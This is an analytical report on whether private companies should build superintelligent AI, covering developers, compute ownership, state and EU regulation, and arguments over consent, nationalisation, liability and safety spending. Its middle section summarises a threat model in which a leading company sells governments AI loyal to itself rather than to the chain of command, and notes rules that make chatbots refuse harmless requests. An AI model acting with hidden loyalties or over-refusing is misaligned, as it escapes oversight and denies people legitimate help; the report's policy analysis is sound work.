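# Should private companies be entrusted with developing superintelligent AI?

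## Who builds frontier AI now, and what it means to entrust it to companies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single system can write software, summarise a lawsuit and work on a mathematical proof, though it wasn't built specifically for any of these tasks. The organisations that train these systems, known as developers, use tens of thousands of specialised chips to process huge amounts of text, code and images, from which the model learns its skills. The leading developers are private companies, most of them American. Several say they are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work.

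Lawmakers define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, because "most capable" is too vague for a statute. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The European Union applies its strictest duties to models above 10²⁵, a tenth of that. Only a handful of models had passed the 10²⁶ threshold by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then a model could exceed the threshold and still be well behind the frontier, which is why California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

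There is no agreed test for superintelligence, or even for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the roughly human-level stage that most people expect to come first. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the companies' definitions of AGI. OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Google as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Leaked documents tied Microsoft and OpenAI's contractual definition to $100 billion in profits. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order in September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term for now means exactly what the old one did, so a federal notice about "super intelligence" may concern ordinary AI such as spam filters.

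Views on how near superintelligence is vary widely. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by three of the company's leaders, called it conceivable that by 2033 AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. Some people now plan on much less time. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, took up the subject in November 2026 after reading an essay on how to prepare for AGI within a year. Fletcher and Khan cite Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, for the idea that a kind of AGI has already arrived, and also a commentator who denies that it ever will. The timing depends largely on whether AI can take over AI research, which might shorten the step from AGI to superintelligence. Companies' own forecasts deserve some skepticism, since appearing close to the goal attracts investment.

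### The developers and their machines

The companies whose leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 make a fair list of the American developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, along with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Advertising profits pay for much of the work at Meta's AI division and at Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Elon Musk controls xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them and have depended on outside money. OpenAI's best-known backer is Microsoft, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. So the same few technology groups develop AI, invest in rival developers, and rent computers to those rivals. Outside the United States, the best-known developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China and Mistral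 in France.

All five American developers, counted with their affiliates, exceed the $500 million in annual revenue at which SB 53 treats a developer as large, but revenue is hard to compare when one developer sells advertising and another sells subscriptions. Computing power is a better measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers some 500 AI supercomputers, using public records. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware, and a power draw of 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Cost and power needs had both been doubling roughly every year, and on that trend the leading machine of June 2026 would cost $14 billion and draw 600 megawatts. The spending plans of 2025 included $80 billion at Microsoft, more than $100 billion at Amazon's cloud division, and up to $500 billion over four years for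 OpenAI's Stargate project.

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Companies then owned less than 40% of the computing performance that Pilz and colleagues could find, while governments and universities owned about 60%. By early 2025 companies owned about 80% and governments and universities about 15%, with the rest under mixed ownership.

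The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, a serious gap because a single large system can change the shares. But governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so most of the missing systems are probably private, and the true shift toward private ownership may well be larger. The more important caveat seems to be that governments can use machines they don't own by renting them.

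Pilz and colleagues attribute this shift to money. Summit and its sister machine Sierra served many branches of science, and their budgets grew slowly. In the early 2020s companies showed that a large training run could yield a product people would pay for, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and the programming assistant Copilot. Investors paid for bigger machines, which produced better models that attracted users and more investment. The two most expensive government systems, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the cost of Colossus. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones, so the gap widened by about 40% a year.

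Companies were the first to put up the money for frontier AI, and governments mostly let them continue. The word "entrust" is slightly misleading because it suggests that somebody weighed the options and chose the companies. As development moved to companies, the public also lost some of its ability to monitor it. Companies are often less open about their research than government and university laboratories, and Pilz and colleagues warn that states may struggle to track what new models can do, or even how much AI infrastructure their own country has.

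### Degrees of trust

A government that dislikes this default has more choices than seizing the companies or leaving them alone. Roughly in order of how much it takes out of private hands, it could choose:

1. Unregulated private development: companies train and release what they like, subject only to general law.
2. Private development under disclosure rules: companies still decide, but must publish safety plans and report serious incidents.
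3. Licensed private development: a company needs a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a powerful model.
4. Public-private partnership: the state puts in money, chips or staff and gets some of the control.
5. State ownership: the government owns the developer or runs the project itself.
6. A multinational project: several governments run one joint effort and fold national ones into it.
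7. Prohibition: nobody may build superintelligence, whether public or private.

OpenAI itself has supported options well down this list. In 2023 it openly advocated licensing for powerful models, as the Washington think tank recalls in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and its leaders floated a joint project under major governments as one way to coordinate. (Detailed designs for public control are a subject of their own.)

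Countries also drift between these arrangements without announcing it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and export controls rather than a seizure. By that definition it has already begun: Washington has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. The definition is very broad, since a small passive stake gives a government no say over whether a company trains a model. But such a stake does give the government a reason to want the company to prosper, and Kalash worries that a state which is shareholder, customer and regulator at once will regulate less.

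### Where the United States, the European Union and China stand

The United States has no federal statute on the training or release of frontier models, and its disclosure rules come from a few states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for and reduce catastrophic risk. They must follow that framework and may not make misleading statements about it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in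 imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and a negligible share for the leading developers.

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force as of December 2026, though it is often listed alongside California's SB 53, which is. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and from 1 January 2027 developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk documents and report incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). The March amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, so a first violation could cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. New York also created a dedicated office inside its financial regulator with the power to write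 further rules, which California lacks, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted a third law in July 2026, the first in the country to require yearly outside audits.

Federal oversight of frontier AI is almost entirely voluntary. A June 2026 executive order lets companies show the government their models before release. Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have also signed testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to CSIS.

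The government can still act abruptly. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Trump administration has also tried to override, or preempt, the state laws, but preemption by Congress is far less likely now that the Democrats have won the November midterms, according to National Law Review (2026). California is meanwhile considering stricter rules. On 18 November it published recommendations that include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

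The European Union's AI Act requires more than disclosure but stops short of licensing, because companies can launch a model without approval from the EU's AI Office. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter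 into force in EU* reports that models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. Europe is mostly regulating models built elsewhere. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had 17 times Europe's AI computing power.

China's leading developers are also private companies, but they work more closely with the state. Since August 2023, China's rules on generative AI have required companies to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could sway opinion. In practice, this works much like a licence that applies to releasing a model rather than training one. Kalash describes the country's AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical project, so China's approach probably falls between licensing and partnership.

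### Three separate questions

People who argue about private control often slide between three questions, and evidence on one does little to settle the others.

One question is whether governments can check what the companies do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and public bodies verify their claims. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. Developers must send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is harmed as a result. Moses points out that California does not require audits and sets no safety standard that a model must meet before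 release. Expertise is also scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI.

Even a company that disclosed everything could take a gamble that suits its shareholders, because most of the people a disaster would harm own no shares in it. Economists call such harm to others an externality. Formal models, experiments and the companies' own conduct all help show how large the problem is. Weak checks would be less worrying if the companies' incentives turned out to be sound.

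The remaining question is whether companies have the right to develop superintelligent AI, which no incident record can answer. Even a careful, well-motivated developer that is open to inspection would be making a choice on behalf of billions of people who never gave it the job. Some executives in the industry acknowledge this difficulty. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for superintelligent systems, but that they did not yet know how to design a way of doing so.

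## Arguments of principle about who may build superintelligence

Some people say that no private company should build superintelligence, while others would be far more alarmed if a government built it. Their arguments concern consent, power, ownership and the proper reach of the state. Several of these arguments, even if sound, support a different conclusion from the one their proponents draw.

### Risk without consent

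The argument from consent starts with what people inside the industry believe. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who stayed, responded by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about a 1% chance of death each year for everyone alive. No regulator would knowingly let a factory expose its neighbours to that. The argument then runs:

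1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to a serious risk of death.
2. Nobody may expose others to such a risk unless they agree, or unless an institution that answers to them permits it.
3. The public has not agreed, and it cannot vote a company's directors out.
4. So companies have no right to build superintelligence on their own authority.

On the third premise, *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays about AI's future published in late 2024, one by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the other by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both men wrote as if AGI were inevitable and would go well only with their own companies' involvement. States also promote grand visions, but voters can hold them to account. The sick and the poor, whom both essays present as gaining the most, had no part in writing either one. Because the paper is a close reading of two texts, it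 can't show whether they persuaded anyone.

The best reply is that hardly anyone consents individually to the risks that others impose. People live near power stations and under flight paths because a legitimate government allows it. Washington knows what the developers are doing and has mostly let them continue, which is permission of a sort. The benefits count as well. Altman said in October 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology, as Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, reports, because he expects the good uses to outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude. (He was talking about hacks, scams and misuse, not extinction.)

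Failing to object is a weak form of consent to a risk this large. But the argument from consent also counts against an American government project, which would impose the same risk on foreigners. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and someone in Lagos or Jakarta can't vote out Altman or the American president. If the argument works, it favours a joint project of many countries, or no project at all. For Americans themselves, having their elected government license private companies might satisfy it as well as public ownership would.

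### A company as strong as a state

A company might also succeed too well. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, a June essay by a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, traces how a lead of a few months could become power over governments:

1. Defence against AI comes to depend on AI. Programmers already need AI to patch software flaws as fast as AI can find them, and auditors, police forces and armies would have to follow.
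2. For now, no company is far ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years.
3. AI then speeds up AI research enormously, so that a lead of a few months covers far more progress than before.
4. The leader's system outclasses everything else, and neither ordinary institutions nor rival AI systems can defend against it. People would need the company's AI to protect them from the company's AI.
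5. The company can use this position in two ways. It can sell the government AI that is loyal to the company or its chief executive rather than to the chain of command. Or it can keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military.

The outcome depends on how much AI speeds up research in the third step, as Cotra openly acknowledges. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If AI makes research ten times faster, that lead equals two and a half years of progress at today's pace. If AI only doubles the speed, it equals six months, and rival systems would probably still be some use as a defence. The last step also takes more than software, since weapons require materials, factories and tests that an army might notice. Cotra calls that route plausible, which seems about right.

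The industry has discussed something similar. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

The most serious objection is that a government would act before a company got that far. A reader named Linch made this point in a comment on Cotra's essay. Linch predicted partial or full nationalisation, with the executive branch largely deciding the systems' goals and when models are released. Linch didn't find this reassuring, because the government would then have both an army and the power that Cotra fears.

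Instead of state ownership, Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would check both. But the first rule would put even the most dangerous models on the market.

### Power in many hands or in one

Many defenders of private development also base their case on a fear of concentrated power. They reason that whoever controls advanced AI gains influence over what people know and do, and that several companies competing for customers keep one another in check. They think private development is safer because a state project would replace those companies with one institution that already has police and an army. Adam Thierer made a similar argument in June 2026 for R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. He quotes the free-speech advocate Greg Lukianoff,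 who warns that "a government monopoly on advanced AI" would let the state distort knowledge as well as censor it.

The strongest part of the case against governments building superintelligence is that they also control the army. A court can order a company to stop and the police will enforce the order, but it is much harder to say who would stop a government that had both the best AI and the only army.

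Competition is a weaker safeguard. A customer who dislikes one chatbot's politics can switch to another, but switching doesn't protect people from a catastrophe caused by a company they never dealt with. Only a handful of companies lead the field, and some of them depend on one another for money and computers. If Cotra is right about the speed-up, the competition could end by itself. She considers keeping several companies level with one another, but notes that a tighter race leaves each of them less room for safety work. Dispersing power in this way therefore helps protect people from tyranny but exposes them to more accidents.

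Thierer fears, more specifically, that the state would use the technology against its own citizens. He thinks governments have long used control of communications for censorship and surveillance, and he gives recent American cases. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. Officials could use a government stake in an AI company to pressure it in the same way over its models' answers.

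The Carr case partly undercuts Thierer's conclusion, because private ownership didn't shield the broadcasters Carr threatened. A state can also buy AI from private companies. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when Anthropic turned down a Pentagon contract that lacked explicit bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, OpenAI agreed to a deal within hours. OpenAI says its contract preserves the same limits by other means, but one company's refusal protects citizens only if its competitors refuse too. Thierer's examples are good evidence for strict legal limits on how governments use AI, and those limits would be just as necessary if companies built it.

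### What the public put in

A different argument is that the technology already belongs partly to the public. In May 2026, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. In the notes to DBS's *Kopi Time E178*, a podcast episode about the reaction to their proposal, Baig lists their grounds as public safety, strategic importance, distributional fairness and "common imperative".

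Khanna (2026) argues from fairness in the column *Who should own AI?* that people who supply what an enterprise needs deserve a share of what it earns. Governments paid for decades of the research behind today's AI, and nearly everyone helped produce the data that the models learn from. On this argument, the public should receive a dividend, much as a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) pays out its returns.

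Senator Bernie Sanders makes a similar claim in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026) but goes further. He would have the largest companies hand over half their shares and give the government board seats and the power to block decisions.

Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) replies that "influence does not create ownership". It argues that every inventor builds on earlier inventions and every business uses public roads, so a debt of this kind would give the state a claim on everything. The comparison is imperfect because developers train on the texts themselves, which is more than being influenced by them.

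UnHerd (2026) raises the harder problem that the data behind AI didn't come only from Americans, whereas the oil behind Norway's wealth fund belongs to the territory it comes out of. If supplying data creates a claim, Brazil and Kenya have one too. In *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a trade-law blogger similarly asks a supporter of public shareholding whether other governments could also take stakes.

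Even if the public's claim is good, it is a claim to money, and a songwriter who collects royalties from a radio station doesn't get to run the station. The companies have already conceded much of that claim. As Sanders points out, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and Anthropic has proposed national funds with stakes in AI. Public control needs a separate justification. Sanders argues that a few billionaires are deciding humanity's future "with virtually no democratic input", but this is the argument from consent again, and the public's contribution adds little to it. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) quote this line in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) and share the worry about concentrated power, but they reject the fund as the answer.

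The left is also divided over nationalising AI. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict that AI will devastate livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. Another Jacobin article, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), describes AI as a tool for cheapening labour, which a change of owner would not alter. People who worry about extinction could make a similar argument, since public ownership would not make a system that nobody can control any safer.

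### Weapons and uranium

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, makes the bluntest argument for a takeover. In his October column he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction. He argues that private citizens may not own such weapons, because control over them belongs to the sovereign people, so the state must take the companies. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he adds that the owners should get nothing in return. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

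Ackerman's evidence for the first premise is uneven. He opens with a bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, but a threshold for blocking a model does not permit harm below it, and California's law uses similar figures to define catastrophic risk. He also suspects that the companies' talk of doom may be a sales pitch. If it is, the state would have no weapon to confiscate, although it might be able to prosecute the companies for fraud. Hubinger's estimate is better evidence for Ackerman's case because Hubinger still works at Anthropic.

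Baig and Annett compare advanced AI to nuclear technology. Because nuclear technology can produce both electricity and bombs, states control it and treaties restrict its spread. Advanced AI could cure diseases or help someone design a deadly pathogen, so they suggest that it may deserve similar treatment.

Khanna answers that uranium is a physical substance, so guards can secure reactors and inspectors can detect diverted fuel. He considers AI harder to control because it is code and know-how that has already spread through universities, open-source projects and freely downloadable Chinese models. He also asks what a government would nationalise, since the industry includes chip plants, data centres and thousands of small firms whose products could never cause a catastrophe. He writes from Singapore, which specialises in those products, and argues that nationalisation there would mostly frighten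 away investors.

Khanna is right that nobody can recall a model from millions of laptops. But an old model on a laptop doesn't enable its owner to train the next frontier model. That takes a huge, power-hungry site like xAI's Colossus, which a state can find and fence off. Khanna also concedes that the nuclear comparison is strongest for frontier models, and he wants the state to "hold the keys" to the few systems capable of a meltdown. The debate over superintelligence concerns only those systems.

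The remaining disagreement is over whether the state should own the development of superintelligence or regulate private companies that do it, and the comparison with nuclear technology doesn't settle it. The American government owns the country's nuclear weapons, but private companies run most of its reactors under federal licence. Advocates of state ownership therefore have to explain why superintelligence is more like a nuclear weapon than a reactor.

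### Who would do it better

In his argument from competence, Thierer claims that nobody knows in advance which technical approaches will work. Markets, he says, try many of them and drop the failures. Officials would choose approaches for political reasons, and companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials. He concludes that state-directed AI would stagnate and America would fall behind its rivals.

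His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and fares. It protected the existing airlines so thoroughly that the economist President Carter appointed to help fix it decided to abolish it. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has also found political interference and patronage in state-owned companies. The airline example is good evidence that an industry can capture its regulator, but weaker evidence about a state laboratory, because the board did not try to develop technology.

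Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point to America's record of public work in fields from space to telecommunications. They also note that the founders of OpenAI, and later Anthropic, feared what unrestrained companies would do with AI, but both companies then followed market incentives themselves. A state project could hire many of the same researchers and so keep their skills, although a government would probably struggle to match their pay.

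A more basic problem is that being faster and more inventive is an advantage only if faster is better. Khanna expects that nationalised laboratories might build safer AI but would very likely build "slower and less capable AI", and he counts this against them. Many people would accept that trade for superintelligence. Amodei told CBS News that the pace of progress was "a warning sign that we need to slow down". Thierer would answer that foreign competitors won't slow down. This is the central issue, because a slower project could be very damaging if a hostile state is close behind, but slowness looks more like a benefit if rivals are far behind or willing to make a deal.

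### Real companies and ideal governments

Advocates of state control often list the companies' faults without examining the state's. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, calls this a fallacy, borrowing from a 1969 article by the economist Harold Demsetz. The economist Kenneth Arrow had argued that private firms spend too little on risky research compared with an ideal economy, so government or another non-profit body should pay for some of it. Demsetz replied that studying only private firms cannot show whether a government would do better. He used the term "Nirvana approach" for comparing the real world with an ideal and declaring the real world inefficient.

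Zhang finds three versions of the mistake in AI policy. The first is assuming that government would do better than companies, as when people who propose licences and audits describe the companies' profit motive but not the government's lack of expertise and slow reactions. The second is expecting safety without trade-offs. China's rules on generative AI, for instance, set a standard so close to zero risk that chatbots would refuse many harmless requests. The third is wishing that people were different, as when reformers want a chatbot to be more truthful than any human has ever been.

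This rule of argument is sound, and arguments for public ownership often break it. But it also applies to arguments for private markets, and Thierer's critics could accuse him of comparing real agencies with an idealised market. Zhang also says explicitly that the article refutes no particular proposal.

Zhang's more positive claim is that companies under enough market pressure will keep making their systems safer voluntarily. This claim applies poorly to superintelligence. Zhang says self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement. Users can tell when a chatbot is rude or useless, but they can't see the dangers of a model that a company is still testing in private. And if a system caused human extinction, no customers would remain to put pressure on the company.

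### What the executives say

The heads of two leading developers have themselves expressed doubts about private control. In September 2026 Amodei told CBS News that it had "always been very strange" for a private company to build this technology, and that he agreed with the people who ask why government isn't doing it. He said he would give it up to "the right combination of governments", because one government alone could abuse it as easily as one company. He then qualified this, saying he didn't know about handing it over but favoured oversight or joint governance by democracies.

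Altman had gone almost as far six months earlier, while answering questions on X about OpenAI's Pentagon contract. According to Kahn, he said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this didn't seem "super likely on current trajectory". He was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives over officials who answer to voters. He said he was terrified of AI companies that "act like they have more power than the government", and of a government that approved domestic mass surveillance.

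Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) describes Altman as deferring to elected government, while Anthropic appears to see a moral duty to check the government when it conflicts with the company's mission. Altman's position respects voters more, but it offers little protection if they choose badly. Anthropic's position might restrain a bad government, but it would let a private company decide which governments are bad.

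These remarks carry some weight because they run against the speakers' commercial interest, but they required little of either man. Amodei would yield to a coalition that doesn't exist yet, and Altman prefers a project he doesn't expect to happen. Neither offered to stop development in the meantime. Barkett noticed the same habit in their 2024 essays and calls it "qualified acknowledgment", meaning that the writer concedes a real risk and then makes it part of a hopeful story.

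### Whether anyone should build it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think it makes no difference who owns the laboratory, because superintelligence would destroy the world whoever built it. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on the book's website, they write that if OpenAI shut down tomorrow, another company or nation "would destroy the world in its stead". They think only a global halt would help.

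They don't want the companies to have any vote on a halt, and say that people who train AI models for a living "shouldn't be getting veto power" over efforts to stop them. They would have governments ask people who understand chips, data centres and the monitoring of foreign powers how to enforce a halt.

Amodei gave CBS News two reasons against a ban: the world would never get the medical cures, and other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway. The second is a good argument against a ban in America alone, but Yudkowsky and Soares are proposing a worldwide ban. Amodei himself would like countries to agree on a speed limit for AI progress, possibly modeled on the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. He isn't sure that this is possible, because the military advantage of pulling ahead is so large.

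The deeper disagreement is about how likely a disaster is. Amodei thinks one is very unlikely if developers build superintelligence in the right way, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect one whichever company or country gets there first. Someone who rejects their near-certainty could still want to wait. Even at Hubinger's figure of a 10% chance, a pause long enough to remove most of the danger could be worth a great deal, although people would die in the meantime of diseases that AI might have cured. A global halt would also require giving governments, the institutions Thierer trusts least, broad power to inspect data centres anywhere and shut them down.

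## Why a single company may accept more risk than the public would

A company would have reasons to hurry even if it were the only one in the world that could build superintelligence and nobody could overtake it. Sales would start sooner, and its expensive chips would be earning money instead of just ageing. Well-meaning and competent people at the company could still accept more risk than the public would, because shareholders would keep much of the gain from going faster, while most of the harm from a disaster would be an externality, borne by other people.

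*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) illustrates the problem with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 vehicles for a brake fault. Buyers will pay for brakes that protect them, so a carmaker has a commercial reason to make good ones. But the fault could also have killed a pedestrian, who had no say in which car the driver bought. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, expect companies to spend too little on protecting people like the pedestrian.

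### When the damage exceeds what the company is worth

The law usually makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, so that the victims' loss becomes the company's loss too. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why this fails when the harm exceeds what the responsible party can pay. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, since either would take everything they have. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof.

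A very rich company can be judgment-proof too. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a system early, but hurrying adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would do $50 trillion of harm. (American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so this is equivalent to five million deaths.) The public's expected loss is 0.1% of $50 trillion, or $50 billion. The company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Hurrying gains the company $19 billion on average, so it releases the system early.

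The company would also hurry if the danger were much greater. Its expected loss reaches $20 billion only when hurrying adds two percentage points to the risk, and by then the public's expected loss is $1 trillion.

Speed also benefits other people. If an early release were worth more than another $30 billion to customers, patients and everyone else, the total gain would exceed the $50 billion expected loss, and the public would want the company to hurry. But the company would hurry either way, because its decision doesn't depend on how much other people benefit.

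Liability works much better for smaller accidents. Suppose the same company could earn $20 million by skipping some security tests, and that this added one percentage point to the chance of a cyberattack costing $5 billion. The expected damage is $50 million. The company could pay the $5 billion in full, so if the courts would hold it liable, it runs the tests because its own expected loss exceeds the $20 million gain. Harms from AI have so far been small enough for such a company to pay for. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading developers recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Good conduct over risks like these would be weak evidence of how a company treats a risk it could never pay for.

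In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do harm L, the public wants the company to minimise x + p(x)L. A company that cares only about its average return and has assets y, smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead. The public wants the company to keep spending until another dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected harm. If y is a fiftieth of L, as in the $50 trillion example, the company stops when another dollar would still prevent $50 of expected harm. The company may also build something that it shouldn't build at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

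Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of this effect, but he doubts that it is the main problem in frontier AI. He asks whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Given their mid-2025 finances, OpenAI and Anthropic might have gone bankrupt unless investors had put in more money, but both have grown a great deal since.

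But Trout's test depends on the size of the insurance market, and the losses from a catastrophe could far exceed it. No company could pay $50 trillion in damages. His better objection is that the theory assumes a company cares only about its present assets and not its future profits. A market value of $1 trillion already includes the profits investors expect, so the example partly allows for this. Trout also doesn't think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. He puts more weight on competition between developers.

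A government laboratory would have a similar problem. Its officials wouldn't collect the $20 billion, but they wouldn't personally pay for the damage either, and prestige or a military lead could tempt them to hurry. Voters could punish them afterwards, which gives them some reason to be careful.

### What safety is worth to everyone

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what the public would pay to reduce the risk if it could decide, using the value of a statistical life, a standard tool of American regulators. This value is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, and is usually put at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than American output per person in a year (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, avoiding that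 1% risk could justify spending 5–10% of income each year.

This is the value of removing the risk, but money may not be able to remove it, so Jones builds a model in which spending has limited effect. The baseline is a one-time extinction risk of 1% about a decade away. Only half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger arrives. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life lowers that figure to 8.3%. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting a future population the size of today's raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

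Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% and the other assumptions widely. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

The zeros occur because spending isn't worthwhile when the product of three numbers is below one: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of removing that risk, measured in years of income. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the extinction risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product drops to 0.3. So someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, or who thinks nobody knows how to reduce the risk by spending money, can accept Jones's method and still spend nothing.

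The 8.1% average is not a measurement, since it depends on ranges that Jones chose. The $100,000 figure from the first step is much more reliable. In August 2025 slides with the same title, Jones claimed more modestly that $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is "straightforward to justify".

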